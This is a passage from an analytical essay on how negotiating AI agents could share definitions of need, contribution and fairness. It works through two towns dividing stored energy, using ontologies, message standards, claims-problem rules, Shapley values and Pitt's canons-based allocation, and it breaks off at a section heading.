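A value taxonomy has no terms for who promised what or who must answer for a broken promise, but an ontology can supply them. The engineering association IEEE (2021) publishes a standard ontology, IEEE 7007-2021, which it intends partly as a reference vocabulary for people in robotics, ethics and related fields. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes its small set of general concepts and four more specialised ontologies, which cover norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency, and violations. The standard's definitions are written in formal logic and explained in ordinary English.

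In this standard, a norm describes how agents should or should not act, and an ethical theory prescribes norms that limit which plans an agent may choose. Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of a robot that advises rescue teams during a flood under two norms. The robot must send emergency services to high-risk areas, and it must not evacuate people into an unsafe area. If the destination of a planned evacuation has the property "unsafe", a rule activates the second norm and disables the evacuation.

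The towns could use the same concepts to record that an offer of 60–30 follows a norm of dividing by need and breaks a norm of dividing by contribution. The standard also has a category, "ethical dilemma", for cases in which norms conflict or no option is clearly acceptable. But by design it prescribes no particular norms or ethical theories, so the towns would have to write both norms themselves. Houghtaling and colleagues list explanations, queries, answers and task assignments as the types of communication, so the towns would probably have to add offers and acceptances too.

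The part on violations might be more useful to them, because a promise made by software is worth more if somebody has to answer for it. The standard provides terms for who detected a violation, who is responsible and on what grounds. It does not allow an autonomous system acting alone to bear the responsibility, because such a system has neither legal personality nor moral agency. If South's agent drew more than the agreed amount, the record would have to connect the violation to people, such as the agent's designers or the officials who configured it.

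Two agents that both follow the standard might still draw different conclusions. Many developers prefer the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which can express less than the standard's logic, and Houghtaling and colleagues say that the translation into OWL is only approximate. An agent using the OWL version may therefore miss conclusions that follow from the full version. Houghtaling and colleagues also expect better validation as people build applications on the standard. So far, its publication is evidence that a committee could agree on the terms, but not that the terms work well in practice.

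ValueNet is an ontology of values. *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology* (De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano, 2022) turns two psychological theories into formal definitions. One is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, whose later version arranges 19 values in a circle, with conflicting motivations on opposite sides. A computer can infer from the definitions that promoting other people's wellbeing has a social focus and is opposed to pursuing personal success. The other is moral foundations theory, which, as De Giorgis and Gangemi (2023) summarise it, proposes six values as universal across cultures: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

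The core of ValueNet distinguishes situations in which an agent judges something by a value, commits to a value, or recognises that a value is present. Negotiators would need the first two, but the tool that De Giorgis and colleagues describe does the third, by detecting values in text. It turns a sentence into a network of linked concepts and looks up each concept in a list of triggers. For example, "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship" triggers subversion and oppression. Such a tool might detect that both towns' agents are talking about fairness, but it does not assess whether 60–30 is a fair division.

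According to Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, in *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, researchers who build value-aware agents lacked a common language for even basic notions. Some said that an action or a norm agrees with a value in itself, while others looked only at the states of the world that it leads to. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wrote an ontology that can represent both approaches. They used it to encode three published models, including Osman and d'Inverno's, and it automatically calculated the alignment scores for examples from their paper.

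This ontology treats a value taxonomy as something an agent states, not as a fact about the world, which seems well suited to negotiation. It can therefore hold both North's statement that fairness means dividing by need and South's statement that it means dividing by contribution, without contradiction. It can also record agents' arguments for their statements. However, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested whether the ontology could represent the published models, not whether agents that use it agree more easily.

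### Message standards

Agents also need to know what kind of message they have received. If North's agent sends "60–30", it may be making an offer, reporting what happened last month or asking a question. To address this, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) completed a standard in 2002 that defined 22 types of message, including proposals, acceptances and rejections. Each message could also name the ontology that defined its terms, and an agent that rejected a proposal was supposed to give its reason.

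So FIPA's language let agents give reasons and name a moral vocabulary, but it did not supply that vocabulary. South's agent could reject the 60–30 division on the grounds that it ignored contribution, provided both agents already had an ontology that defined "contribution".

FIPA also defined its message types by what the sender believes and intends. An agent that sends an "inform" message must believe that the content is true, but nobody outside the agent can inspect its beliefs to check. A shared language for moral claims would have the same problem if it defined commitments by what an agent sincerely values. Commitments would be easier to enforce if the language defined them by what the agent must do.

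*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) names two newer standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, as part of the basis for an economy of AI agents. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 to let agents advertise their skills, assign each other tasks, and exchange text, files and structured data. In their 2025 versions, neither standard defined terms for values, norms or fairness, and neither had a message type for an offer, which FIPA's language had. But an Agent2Agent message can carry structured data in any format the two sides agree on, so developers could put a value taxonomy inside one without changing the standard.

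Agents can often negotiate without any moral vocabulary. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants that want to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency, which the first can spend on a later request. This works because both users start with a budget that neither disputes. The towns can't yet trade energy this way because they disagree about how many of the 90 units belong to each of them.

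### Structured values behind natural language

AI agents built on language models can exchange ordinary sentences, so they may not need a taxonomy or an ontology to understand each other. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues accept natural language as the medium but argue that the agents need something more structured behind it.

They first argue that if agents exchange only rankings of outcomes, the reasons behind the rankings are lost. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because free speech helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because it protects people's dignity. From the rankings alone, the groups seem to differ only in taste, although they could have debated their reasons and perhaps revised their positions. In the towns example, a ranking would show that North prefers 60–30 but not that it has hospitals to heat.

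Plain text keeps the reasons but does not fix what they mean. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student asking an AI system that has been told to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. Each could count as "helpful", and the system may choose differently next time. Edelman and colleagues add that text mixes values with slogans. When people contribute a phrase such as "Family Values", they may be stating a view about the welfare of children or only showing which political side they are on.

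They propose "thick models of value", which limit what counts as a value without dictating which values to hold. They compare this to grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. In one such model, by Klingefjord and colleagues, a value is something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who begins with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" may, after reflection, describe paying attention to whether the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser, and the researchers combine these judgements into a network called a moral graph.

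Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence that structured values can make disputes less heated. But the participants were answering a question about what a chatbot should say to someone else, not dividing a resource they needed themselves. People who stand to lose 30 units of energy may be less generous.

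The same approach might help the residents of the two towns. Those in North might say they look at whether anyone will be without heat, and those in South at whether families who saved up for solar panels can count on getting the benefit. These are better starting points for a conversation than "need" and "contribution" because each side can probably recognise the other's concern as decent. They are less useful for settling the numbers because a meter can't measure whether a family can count on a benefit.

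The format is also not fully neutral. The moral graph leaves out considerations that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. South's residents may believe that contributors deserve a return, which would count as a value. They may instead believe that rewarding contributors encourages people to build more panels, which might not count because it is a means to an end. A shared language that left out the second reason would weaken South's case before the negotiation began.

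Edelman and colleagues propose that negotiating agents state their value-based commitments in this structured form. They also suggest that agents could judge a proposed agreement both by what they gain and by whether they can justify it to each party and to the outside institutions that would enforce it. Under this test, South's agent could not offer 30–60 merely because it expected North to give in. It would need a reason it could give to North's residents, and perhaps to a court.

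Edelman and colleagues leave open how to formalise commitments so that they provably lead to cooperation, how to assess the integrity of an AI negotiator, and how to evaluate whether an agreement is justifiable. They describe thick models of value in general as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The question of justifiability may be the hardest for the towns, because each agent will judge what it can justify by its own ethical framework.

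### What a formal language adds to ordinary words

FIPA's designers needed a formal language because the software of their time could not follow an argument in English, as language models now can. Language models can also discuss whether need matters more than contribution, suggest considerations that nobody has listed, and request clarification. This weakens one of the original reasons for a formal language. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* assumed that only humans could connect an abstract value with a concrete goal, but a language model can at least propose such connections during a negotiation. If the agents can already explain themselves, a formal vocabulary might only restrict what they say.

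I think the best reply concerns commitments more than understanding.

Suppose South's agent promises to "be reasonable about urgent needs". If it later refuses a 45–45 split, nobody can be sure whether it has broken its promise. Suppose instead it promises to accept any division that gives each town at least half of what it needs and gives South at least 45 units. North needs at least 40 units and South at least 20, so 45–45 qualifies, and refusing it would clearly break the promise. North's agent can check this by comparing two numbers with the terms, without knowing whether South's agent sincerely cares about need.

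A formal definition also gives both agents the same interpretation of a term. Two language models from different companies may interpret "urgent need" differently, and so may two versions of the same model. If the definition is a calculation on agreed data, they should get the same result. An outsider can repeat the calculation later to audit the agreement. This partly meets Rawls's demand that the public be able to see that an argument about justice is sound, since the residents of each town could ask an independent engineer to check the figures.

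The uHelp example illustrates one limit of these advantages. In words, Osman and d'Inverno say that fairness for the single mothers means not asking for more help than one volunteers. But their formula requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be greater than 1, so a member who asked for ten favours and offered one would pass, and a member who offered ten and asked for one would fail. The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same problem, because it rises as a member asks for more.

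This looks like a simple slip, and it doesn't affect the general model. But two agents that adopted the formula would agree on its meaning and both reward the greedy members whom the mothers wanted to exclude. An unambiguous formula can still fail to express what people intended. The formula does make the mistake easy to find, since anyone can try it on a few imaginary members. A similar confusion in a long conversation between two language models might be harder to notice.

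Formal definitions can also shift ambiguity from the wording to the data. The towns may agree that need means the energy required for essential services and then disagree about whether heating a swimming pool is essential. Somebody has to decide how to enter the pool in the data, which takes the same kind of judgement as interpreting a sentence. An audit can confirm that South's agent applied its stated rule correctly, but it can't show why the agent chose that rule. The agent might have tried a hundred definitions of contribution and presented the one that benefited South most as its principle.

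It is unclear whether a formal language would help the weaker side. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. When agents argue freely, some of that advantage may come from being more persuasive. A formal language could reduce this advantage, because a less capable agent can check arithmetic as well as a more capable one. But the more capable agent would also be better at finding definitions that favour its own side. An experiment could compare the two effects by having the same pairs of unequal agents settle a dispute once in ordinary language and once with formal definitions.

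The agents could combine forms, using ordinary language to explain their concerns and discover options, and then writing the terms they agree on as checkable properties. A message standard could carry both, and an ontology could record who made each commitment and who is accountable for it. The towns would still have to decide which version prevails if the sentences and the formulas conflict. The formula seems the better choice for the number of units released, because the store's control system has to act on it. The sentences may be better for stating the agreement's purpose, because residents can use them to notice when a formula has gone wrong.

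## Defining need, contribution and fairness

Suppose the towns have chosen a form for their shared language and their agents agree on most of the definitions. Need means the energy a town requires this month, contribution means the energy it put into the store, and both agents trust the figures. North needs 80 units and South needs 40. North put in 30 and South put in 60, and the store holds 90. At least five rules for dividing the energy are compatible with these definitions and figures, and a sincere person could call any of them fair.

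| Division rule | What it equalises | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | The amount each town gets | 45 | 45 |
| Proportional to need | The fraction of its need each town gets | 60 | 30 |
| Equal amounts, capped at need | The amount each town gets, up to what it needs | 50 | 40 |
| Equal shortfalls | The amount by which each town falls short of its need | 65 | 25 |
| Proportional to contribution | The fraction of its deposit each town gets back | 30 | 60 |

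The towns' needs add up to 120 units and the store holds three quarters of that, so dividing in proportion to need gives each town three quarters of what it needs. The capped rule starts from 45 units each, but South needs only 40, so the other 5 go to North. Under equal shortfalls, each town gets 15 units less than it needs, half of the missing 30. The contribution rule returns each town's deposit, since nothing has leaked out of the store.

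Three of these rules divide by need alone, yet they give North between 50 and 65 units. Even if North's agent persuaded South's that need should decide the division, they would still have 15 units to argue about, half the shortage.

In *Needs-Based Justice*, Miller asks whether the people with the greatest needs should always have first claim on resources, or whether resources should be spread more widely, for example in proportion to need. If the town with the greater need came first, North would take its full 80 units and leave South 10. But North may not be the needier town, because it may only have more people. If it had twice South's population, the two towns would need the same amount per person, and an equal share for every resident would give North 60 units and South 30.

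The equal split and the contribution rule both give South more than it needs and North less. Economists usually rule out such allocations with an axiom called claims-boundedness, which holds that nobody should get more than their claim. Ju and Moreno-Ternero (2014), in *Fair allocation of disputed properties*, connect the axiom with theories of private ownership such as Robert Nozick's. If the claims are rightful, meeting everyone's claim comes before giving anyone extra.

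However, the axiom does not define a claim. If South's agent treats each town's deposit as its claim, the claims of 30 and 60 add up to exactly 90, so the store can meet both in full. The 30–60 division then satisfies the axiom, although it breaks it if claims are needs.

### Axioms that separate the need-based rules

Economists call this a claims problem, in which several parties have claims on something and there isn't enough to honour them all. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) cites a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill, who drew on the Talmud's principles of arbitration, as one of the earliest formal treatments. By 2014 the literature had grown enough that Thomson updated his own survey of it in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*. Economists call the capped rule constrained equal awards and the equal-shortfall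 rule constrained equal losses. Their usual method is axiomatic, which means they state a general property that a rule ought to have and then work out which rules have it.

The three need-based rules have much in common. *Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods* (Moulin, 2000) uses axioms about how a division should change when the amount available or the set of claimants changes. One of them, lower composition, in effect requires a rule to give the same totals when the supply arrives in instalments. Suppose the store releases 60 units in the morning and 30 at night, and the towns divide the second batch according to their remaining needs. Under the capped rule, each town gets 30 in the morning, then North gets 20 and South gets 10, for the same 50–40 split as before. The proportional and equal-shortfall rules also give the same totals as before, so neither town has a reason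 to dispute the delivery schedule.

Moulin adds a matching axiom (upper composition) for when the store holds less than expected, and another (consistency) under which the remaining claimants' shares don't change when one claimant takes its share and leaves. If equal claims must also receive equal shares, and the unit of measurement must make no difference, only these three rules satisfy all the axioms. This helps anyone writing a shared language by reducing an endless list of possible formulas to three. Choosing among them takes further axioms, which the three rules don't all satisfy.

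| It makes no difference whether... | Proportional | Capped | Equal shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| a claim for more than the whole store is cut to the size of the store | False | True | False |
| each town first gets whatever would be left after meeting the other's need in full | False | False | True |
| a claimant splits into two claimants | True | False | False |
| the towns divide the energy or divide the shortage | True | False | False |

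Economists call the property in the second row "minimal rights first". Meeting South's need in full would leave 50 units, so it is hard to justify giving North less than 50 on the basis of need. By the same reasoning, South should have at least 10. Allocating these amounts first leaves 30 units to divide and an unmet need of 30 in each town, so all three rules would split the rest 15–15. The total is 65–25. The equal-shortfall rule gives that result even without this first step, but the other two don't.

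The Talmud applies similar reasoning to two people holding a garment, where one claims all of it and the other claims half. Only half is in dispute, so they split that half, and the person claiming all of it gets three quarters. In 1985 Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler published an extension of this principle to any number of claimants. It gives the towns 65–25. It isn't one of the three rules that pass Moulin's tests, because it fails the test of instalments. Dividing 60 units in the morning and 30 at night would give the towns a total of 60–30.

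Splitting matters more for software than for towns because anyone can start another agent in seconds. Suppose North's two districts need 40 units each and register as separate claimants. The capped rule would give each of the three claimants 30 units, raising North's total from 50 to 60. Under equal shortfalls, each claimant would also get 30, so North would lose 5 units by splitting, and separate claimants could gain by merging. Only the proportional rule gives North the same total whether or not it splits. A group that uses the capped rule would therefore need a way to check who is behind each agent.

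The last row of the table shows that an allocation can depend on whether the towns are described as dividing the energy or the shortage. If they divide the 30 missing units in proportion to need, North bears 20 and South 10, which leaves them with 60–30 as before. But an equal split gives 50–40 if they divide the energy, with the usual cap, and 65–25 if they divide the shortage. If a shared language defined "equal" without specifying what should be equal, the two agents could agree to equality and then expect different amounts.

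Ju and Moreno-Ternero derive the same three rules from the absence of envy. Ruling out envy of how much others get leads to capped amounts, ruling out envy of how little they give up leads to equal shortfalls, and ruling out envy of the fraction of their claim they receive leads to proportional shares. Ju and Moreno-Ternero also match the rules to three proposals for allocating rights to emit greenhouse gases: equal emissions per person, an equal burden for everyone, and the principle that the polluter pays. Writing before the Paris Agreement, they described disagreement about fairness as central to the failure to replace the Kyoto Protocol, because countries at different stages of development supported different rules. It seems unlikely that defining the rules more precisely would have led those negotiators to agree.

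Negotiators can also mix rules. According to *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, Thomson has studied weighted averages of the proportional and capped rules, with weights that may depend on the claims. An equally weighted average would give the towns 55–35. The agents can then negotiate the weights instead of choosing between principles, which probably makes a deal easier.

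An axiom is appealing to two AI agents because it covers next month's figures as well as this month's. South's agent might reject 65–25 if it were offered without a reason, but find it hard to object to minimal rights. But an agent can choose an axiom that favours its own side, just as it can with a definition.

### When a town overstates its need

A meter measures contribution as it enters the store, but need is partly a forecast, and North's agent may be the only one able to make it. The agent could report a need of 140 units when the true figure is 80.

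| Rule | North–South, true need of 80 | North–South, stated need of 140 | North's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to need | 60–30 | 70–20 | 10 |
| Equal amounts, capped at need | 50–40 | 50–40 | 0 |
| Equal shortfalls | 65–25 | 90–0 | 25 |

The stated needs now add up to 180 units, so the proportional rule gives each town half of what it asks for. Under equal shortfalls, the towns are 90 units short in total. An equal split would leave each town 45 short, but South asked for only 40, so it gets nothing and North takes the whole store. North then has 10 units more than it really needs while South has no power. A smaller lie would have had the same effect, because each extra unit that North claims brings it another half a unit only until its claim reaches 130, when South's share falls to zero.

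The capped rule gives North 50 units whichever figure it reports. Each town gets its stated need or a ceiling, whichever is lower, and the agents set the ceiling so that the allocations exactly use up the store. Here the ceiling is 50, and it depends on how much South leaves in the store. North's stated need would affect the result only if it were below 50, so raising it from 80 to 140, or to a million, changes nothing. North can't gain by understating its need either, since any claim below 50 would bring it less.

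South, by contrast, already gets everything it asks for. It could raise its share from 40 to 45 units by claiming 45 or more, and it has a reason to do so if it can sell the surplus. The capped rule therefore removes every incentive to exaggerate only when energy beyond a town's need is worth nothing to that town.

Exaggeration doesn't help North because the rule ignores any need North has above 50 units, but this means it ignores real need above that level too. If a cold spell really did raise North's need to 140, North would still get 50 and South would still get everything it needed. Someone who believes that need should decide might reasonably object that this is hardly a rule about need. A rule that responds more to severe need also rewards agents more for inventing it, at least where nobody can check.

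A partial remedy is to cap each claim at the size of the store, so North's 140 would count as 90. The proportional rule would then give North about 62 units and South 28, and the equal-shortfall rule would give them 70 and 20. North's gain from its inflated claim would fall from 10 units to about 2 under the first rule and from 25 to 5 under the second. South's agent could also retaliate. Under the proportional rule without the cap, it could get its 30 units back by claiming 70, but then neither town's stated need would match the energy it requires.

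Another remedy is to check the agents' needs, but checking uses resources. *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (Pitt, Busquets and Riveret, 2013) describes simulations in which agents shared a pool of resources and used some of it to monitor one another. They monitored how much each agent took, which is easier to observe than how much it needed. When cheating was frequent and monitoring was unlimited, the agents could spend the entire pool on monitoring, leaving nothing to allocate. Tolerating a low level of cheating would have been better overall than monitoring excessively. An audit of the towns' needs would presumably face a similar trade-off, although checking two towns once a month should use little energy compared with 90 units.

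### Three measures of contribution

Contribution may be no easier to define than need, even though a meter can record it, because people who want to reward contribution may want to reward different things. The simplest measure is the amount supplied, which gives 30–60.

Another way to measure contribution is by effort. Suppose North had 40 units to spare and put in 30, while South had 100 to spare and put in 60. North gave 75% of what it could and South gave 60%. Dividing the store in proportion to these percentages gives North 50 units and South 40, although North supplied half as much energy. This is closer to how people often think about generosity. However, the agents would have to know how much each town had available, and a town could appear more generous by hiding some of it. Pitt and colleagues assume that nobody else can determine what an agent has available unless that agent discloses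 it or submits to an audit.

The third measure, the Shapley value, is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and credits each party with the difference it makes. Imagine the parties joining a project one at a time, and credit each with the increase in total value when it joins. The increase may depend on who has already joined, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order. For two towns this comes to:

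North's value = ½ × (what North could achieve alone + what both achieve together − what South could achieve alone)

Shapley showed that the Shapley value is the only measure of contribution that meets four conditions. It divides the whole value among the parties, gives interchangeable parties equal shares, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, and makes each party's share of two combined projects equal to the sum of its shares in the separate projects.

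If each town could have stored its own deposit without the other, the formula gives 30–60, the same as the amount supplied. The two measures part when the towns achieve more together than they would separately. Suppose the store works only when it contains some minimum amount:

| Minimum for the store to work | North alone | South alone | Both | Shapley value, North–South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 90 | 30–60 |
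| 50 units | 0 | 60 | 90 | 15–75 |
| 70 units | 0 | 0 | 90 | 45–45 |

The deposits are the same in every row. The rows differ only in what would have happened without the other town, which a meter can't record.

The gap widens if a company owns the battery. The company supplies no energy, so it deserves nothing if contribution is measured by the amount supplied. But the towns could store nothing without it, and the Shapley value (with no minimum) gives the company 45 units, South 30 and North 15. Ethical frameworks would differ on whether this is a fair reward for being indispensable or an excessive rent. The calculation also becomes more demanding as groups grow. A community of twelve, about the average for the French energy schemes, contains more than 4,000 possible smaller groups, and the members would have to agree on what each group could have achieved.

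The same formula can also support the argument from need. O'Neill's paper applied it to claims by defining a group's worth as what would be left once everyone else's claims had been met in full. With needs as the claims, North alone is worth 50 and South alone 10, and the Shapley value gives North 65 units and South 25. The towns would average the same amounts if they took turns drawing first, because North would get 80 units one month and 50 the next. South therefore gets 60 units when the formula runs on deposits and 25 when it runs on needs, so two agents that had agreed only to "use the Shapley value" would still have to agree on which of these to use.

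### Turning Rescher's canons into a queue

Fairness, as most people use the word, involves need, contribution and several other considerations. Jeremy Pitt and his colleagues at Imperial College London have made the fullest attempt to build a system that combines them. They started from Rescher's seven grounds for dividing things, which he called canons. Rescher concluded that people should be treated according to their legitimate claims, which leaves a community to decide which claims are legitimate in its own situation, how to combine them, and what to do when they conflict.

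In the system that Pitt and colleagues simulated, agents share a pool over many rounds. Each agent needs more than it can generate by itself, so it has a reason to pool resources with others. In every round it puts something into the pool, states a demand, receives an allocation and takes something out. It can cheat by holding back resources, exaggerating its demand or taking more than its allocation. The system can't see true needs, so it works from behaviour it can observe:

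| Canon | What the system measures | Who seems to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Average allocation, frequency of allocations, and satisfaction | Agents with the lowest figures |
| Need | Average demand | Agents that demanded least |
| Productive contribution | Average amount put in | Agents that put in most |
| Effort | Rounds spent in the community | The longest-standing members |
| Socially useful service | Rounds spent as head, the role that runs the allocation | Agents that served longest |
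| Supply and demand | Rounds in which the agent took exactly its allocation | The most compliant agents |
| Ability or merit | Not used | |

The last column is partly an inference. Pitt and Mertzani mark each measure with an upward or downward arrow in their lecture slides but don't define the arrows. For equality, Pitt and colleagues explain that they rank agents in increasing order of average allocation, so the agent that has received least comes first, and the slides give that measure an upward arrow. The published description doesn't include the direction of the ranking for need, but its measure, average demand, also has an upward arrow. If the arrows are consistent, the agent that has demanded least comes first.

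This seems backwards for a canon of need. Pitt and colleagues probably wanted to encourage agents to report their needs accurately. An agent that exaggerates its demand moves down the ranking, so the lie that helped so much under equal shortfalls would backfire. But an honest agent with large needs moves down as well. Suppose need alone decided the order in which the towns drew from the store, and the last town took whatever was left. If the smaller demand came first, South would get 40 units and North 50. Reversing the order would give North 80 and South 10, moving 30 units from South to North.

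The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. With three agents, the agent ranked first under a canon gets 3 points, the second gets 2 and the last gets 1. The system multiplies these points by the canon's weight and adds up each agent's points across all the canons. It then queues the agents from highest total to lowest and meets their requests in full, in that order, until the resources run out.

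Pitt and Mertzani work through an example with three agents and three canons, each with a weight of one third:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from canon 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Points from canon 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Points from canon 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted total | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

Agent 3 goes to the front. Only one canon ranks it first, but none ranks it last. Agent 1 is first under canon 1 but goes to the back because the other two canons rank it last.

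The agents then vote on the weights. Each ranks the canons by how highly they ranked it, and canons that ranked it equally share the points between them:

| | Canon 1 | Canon 2 | Canon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's vote | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent 2's vote | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 3's vote | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

Canon 1's total is below the average of 6, so it loses weight. Canon 3's is above the average, so it gains weight, and canon 2 keeps the same weight. Pitt and Mertzani take the idea from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared resources successfully. One of her principles is that the people affected by a rule should help choose and change it.

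In this example the vote helps agent 3, which was already ahead. If the rankings stayed the same, agent 1 would fall further behind in the next round. The equality measures should counteract this over time, because an agent that keeps being served first will soon have a high average allocation.

The vote would not help the two towns much. Suppose they used only need and contribution, and ranked the larger need first, as North would want. North would get 2 points for need and 1 for contribution, South would get the reverse, and with equal weights they would tie. North's agent would vote for need and South's for contribution, so the canons would tie as well and the weights would never change. If they ranked the smaller demand first instead, South would win on both canons. Rankings also ignore the size of differences, so South's deposit of 60 units against North's 30 earns it the same points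 as a deposit of 31 would.

### What the simulations measured

Pitt and colleagues ran the system with randomly generated populations of honest and cheating agents. They compared it with versions that used fixed weights, rationed the pool or allocated it at random. Only the version with all the canons and self-adjusting weights produced a community that lasted and benefited the agents that followed the rules. Given a choice of communities, the rule-followers preferred to join that one. It was also fairer than rationing or fixed weights by the researchers' chosen measure. They present these as general findings without giving the size of the differences, so it is hard to tell how much the votes added.

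They measured fairness with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 100. They applied it to each agent's total allocation divided by its total demand. If we take the towns' needs as their demands, the index is 0 for the 60–30 division, because both towns get the same fraction of what they asked for. It is about 12 for 50–40 and 30 for 30–60. By this measure, division in proportion to stated need is perfectly fair, but South's agent would have no reason to accept that. The index is also calculated from stated demands, even if they are exaggerated. If North claims 140 units and gets 70 while South gets 20, the index is again 0, because each town has received half of what it asked for.

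By the same measure, a series of "rather unfair" allocations added up to a "very fair" result. A queue can produce this pattern because it may satisfy some agents completely in one round and leave others with nothing. In an abstract for a talk, Pitt goes a little further, saying that the allocation at any one time might be very unfair. Averaging over time is reasonable for agents that can wait, such as programs that need computing power at some point this week, but it would do little to help North's hospitals on the night when South was at the front of the queue.

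The simulated agents also had no ethical frameworks. They voted for whichever canons had ranked them highest, so the results apply to self-interested agents who share a list of principles, whereas North and South disagree about the principles themselves. The agents vote only on the weights, while the designers choose the measures and the direction of each ranking. Ostrom distinguished the rules for running a resource from the rules for changing those rules, and Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis note in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* that the higher-level rules are harder to change and take more resources to change. If North's agent found that "need" ranked agents with low demands first, it would try to renegotiate the definition before voting on the weight.

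## Whether a formal definition keeps the concept's meaning

The towns may disagree about whether heating a swimming pool is essential, and the answer can change the division. Suppose North's public pool accounts for 10 of the 80 units the town needs. Excluding the pool lowers North's need to 70 units. Dividing in proportion to need would then give North about 57 units instead of 60, and equal shortfalls would give it 60 instead of 65. The capped rule gives North 50 either way. The agents can therefore agree on a rule and trust the same meter, but up to 5 units can still depend on what they count as a need.

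The towns could settle the matter by writing a definition that includes or excludes pools. But that definition might not capture what their residents mean by "need", and philosophers, lawyers and social scientists have given different reasons for doubting that it would. Some of these reasons apply more strongly to a definition of fairness than to a definition of need.

### Concepts that people go on disputing

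The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that people can dispute the proper use of some concepts endlessly, with good arguments on every side. He imagined a sport, something like skittles, in which each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed and another on direction. The team that plays best is the champion, but there are no points or judges. Each team's supporters try to persuade everyone else that their team is the best and that its strength matters most. Every bowler needs some speed and some direction, so nobody can easily say the teams are playing different games.

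On Gallie's account, people use an essentially contested concept to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently, and what counts as achieving it can change unpredictably with circumstances. People who use the concept know that others use it differently, and they have some appreciation of the others' criteria.

Social justice is one of his examples, and he thinks people describe it in two main ways. In one, a just society gives individuals what they merit. In the other, people cooperate to produce the necessities of a worthwhile life and distribute them so that everyone who cooperates has one. South's agent is close to the first description and North's to the second. Whoever wrote a formula for "fair" would decide which description counted, just as whoever introduced a points system into the bowling would decide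 whether speed or direction scored.

Gallie considers the objection that such disputes are only confusions, in which people use one word for two concepts. He answers that a contested concept meets two conditions that a confused one doesn't. Its users all trace their use back to an example whose authority they accept, and their rivalry plausibly helps preserve what was good in that example. For democracy, he points to a long tradition of revolts against inequality. He doesn't work through the two conditions for social justice, and it is hard to name an example that both North and South would accept as the model of a fair division. So "fair" may be ambiguous rather than contested in his sense. The towns could then replace it with two terms, "proportional to need" and "proportional to contribution". That would end the quarrel about the word, but the towns would still have to decide how to divide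 their one store.

"Need" fits the account less well, since needing energy isn't an achievement. Evidence may be able to settle part of the disagreement about the pool, such as whether the hospital sends patients there for physiotherapy.

Gallie thinks arguing about contested concepts can be worthwhile. In his example of competing teams, an impressive performance by the speed team can give a wavering supporter of another team a good reason to switch, and people who don't switch can still recognise the force of that reason. This is mildly encouraging for negotiators who exchange reasons, at least if their frameworks aren't fixed formulas.

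### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call words such as "good" and "wrong" thin because they evaluate without describing much. Thick concepts both describe and evaluate. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) gives "kind", "courageous", "selfish" and "cruel" as examples. Calling someone cruel describes how they treat others and normally also condemns it. Philosophers disagree about how the description and evaluation combine, and whether the evaluation is part of the concept itself.

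"Need" often both describes and evaluates. "North needs energy for its hospital" describes what will happen without the energy and also suggests that somebody ought to supply it. John McDowell's disentangling argument, included in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of thick concepts (2016), makes this a problem for definitions. McDowell argued that the things people call by such a word may have nothing in common that an outsider could identify without understanding why people care about them. A hospital ward, a school kitchen and a street lamp have little in common physically, but they count as needs because people would be badly off without them. A pool looks like a luxury until someone explains that stroke patients are learning to walk again in it.

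This is a good reason to have people who understand the point of the word write its definition. It doesn't rule out a definition that matches their usage in a small domain. Two towns may use energy for only a few dozen purposes, and if the residents agree about each one, the agents can store the list. But the agents can't use the list to decide what to do about a purpose that isn't on it.

A definition can also preserve what a word describes without preserving its moral force. If the shared language defines need as "energy used for the listed services", South's agent can accept that North's need is 80 units without accepting that this gives North any claim to them. That makes it easier for the agents to agree on figures, but the residents will probably take "North's need is 80 units" as a reason to give North more, even though South's agent never agreed to that. A neutral label such as "listed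 use" would avoid this problem, but the shared language would then lack one of the moral words it was supposed to supply.

### Cases that no definition foresaw

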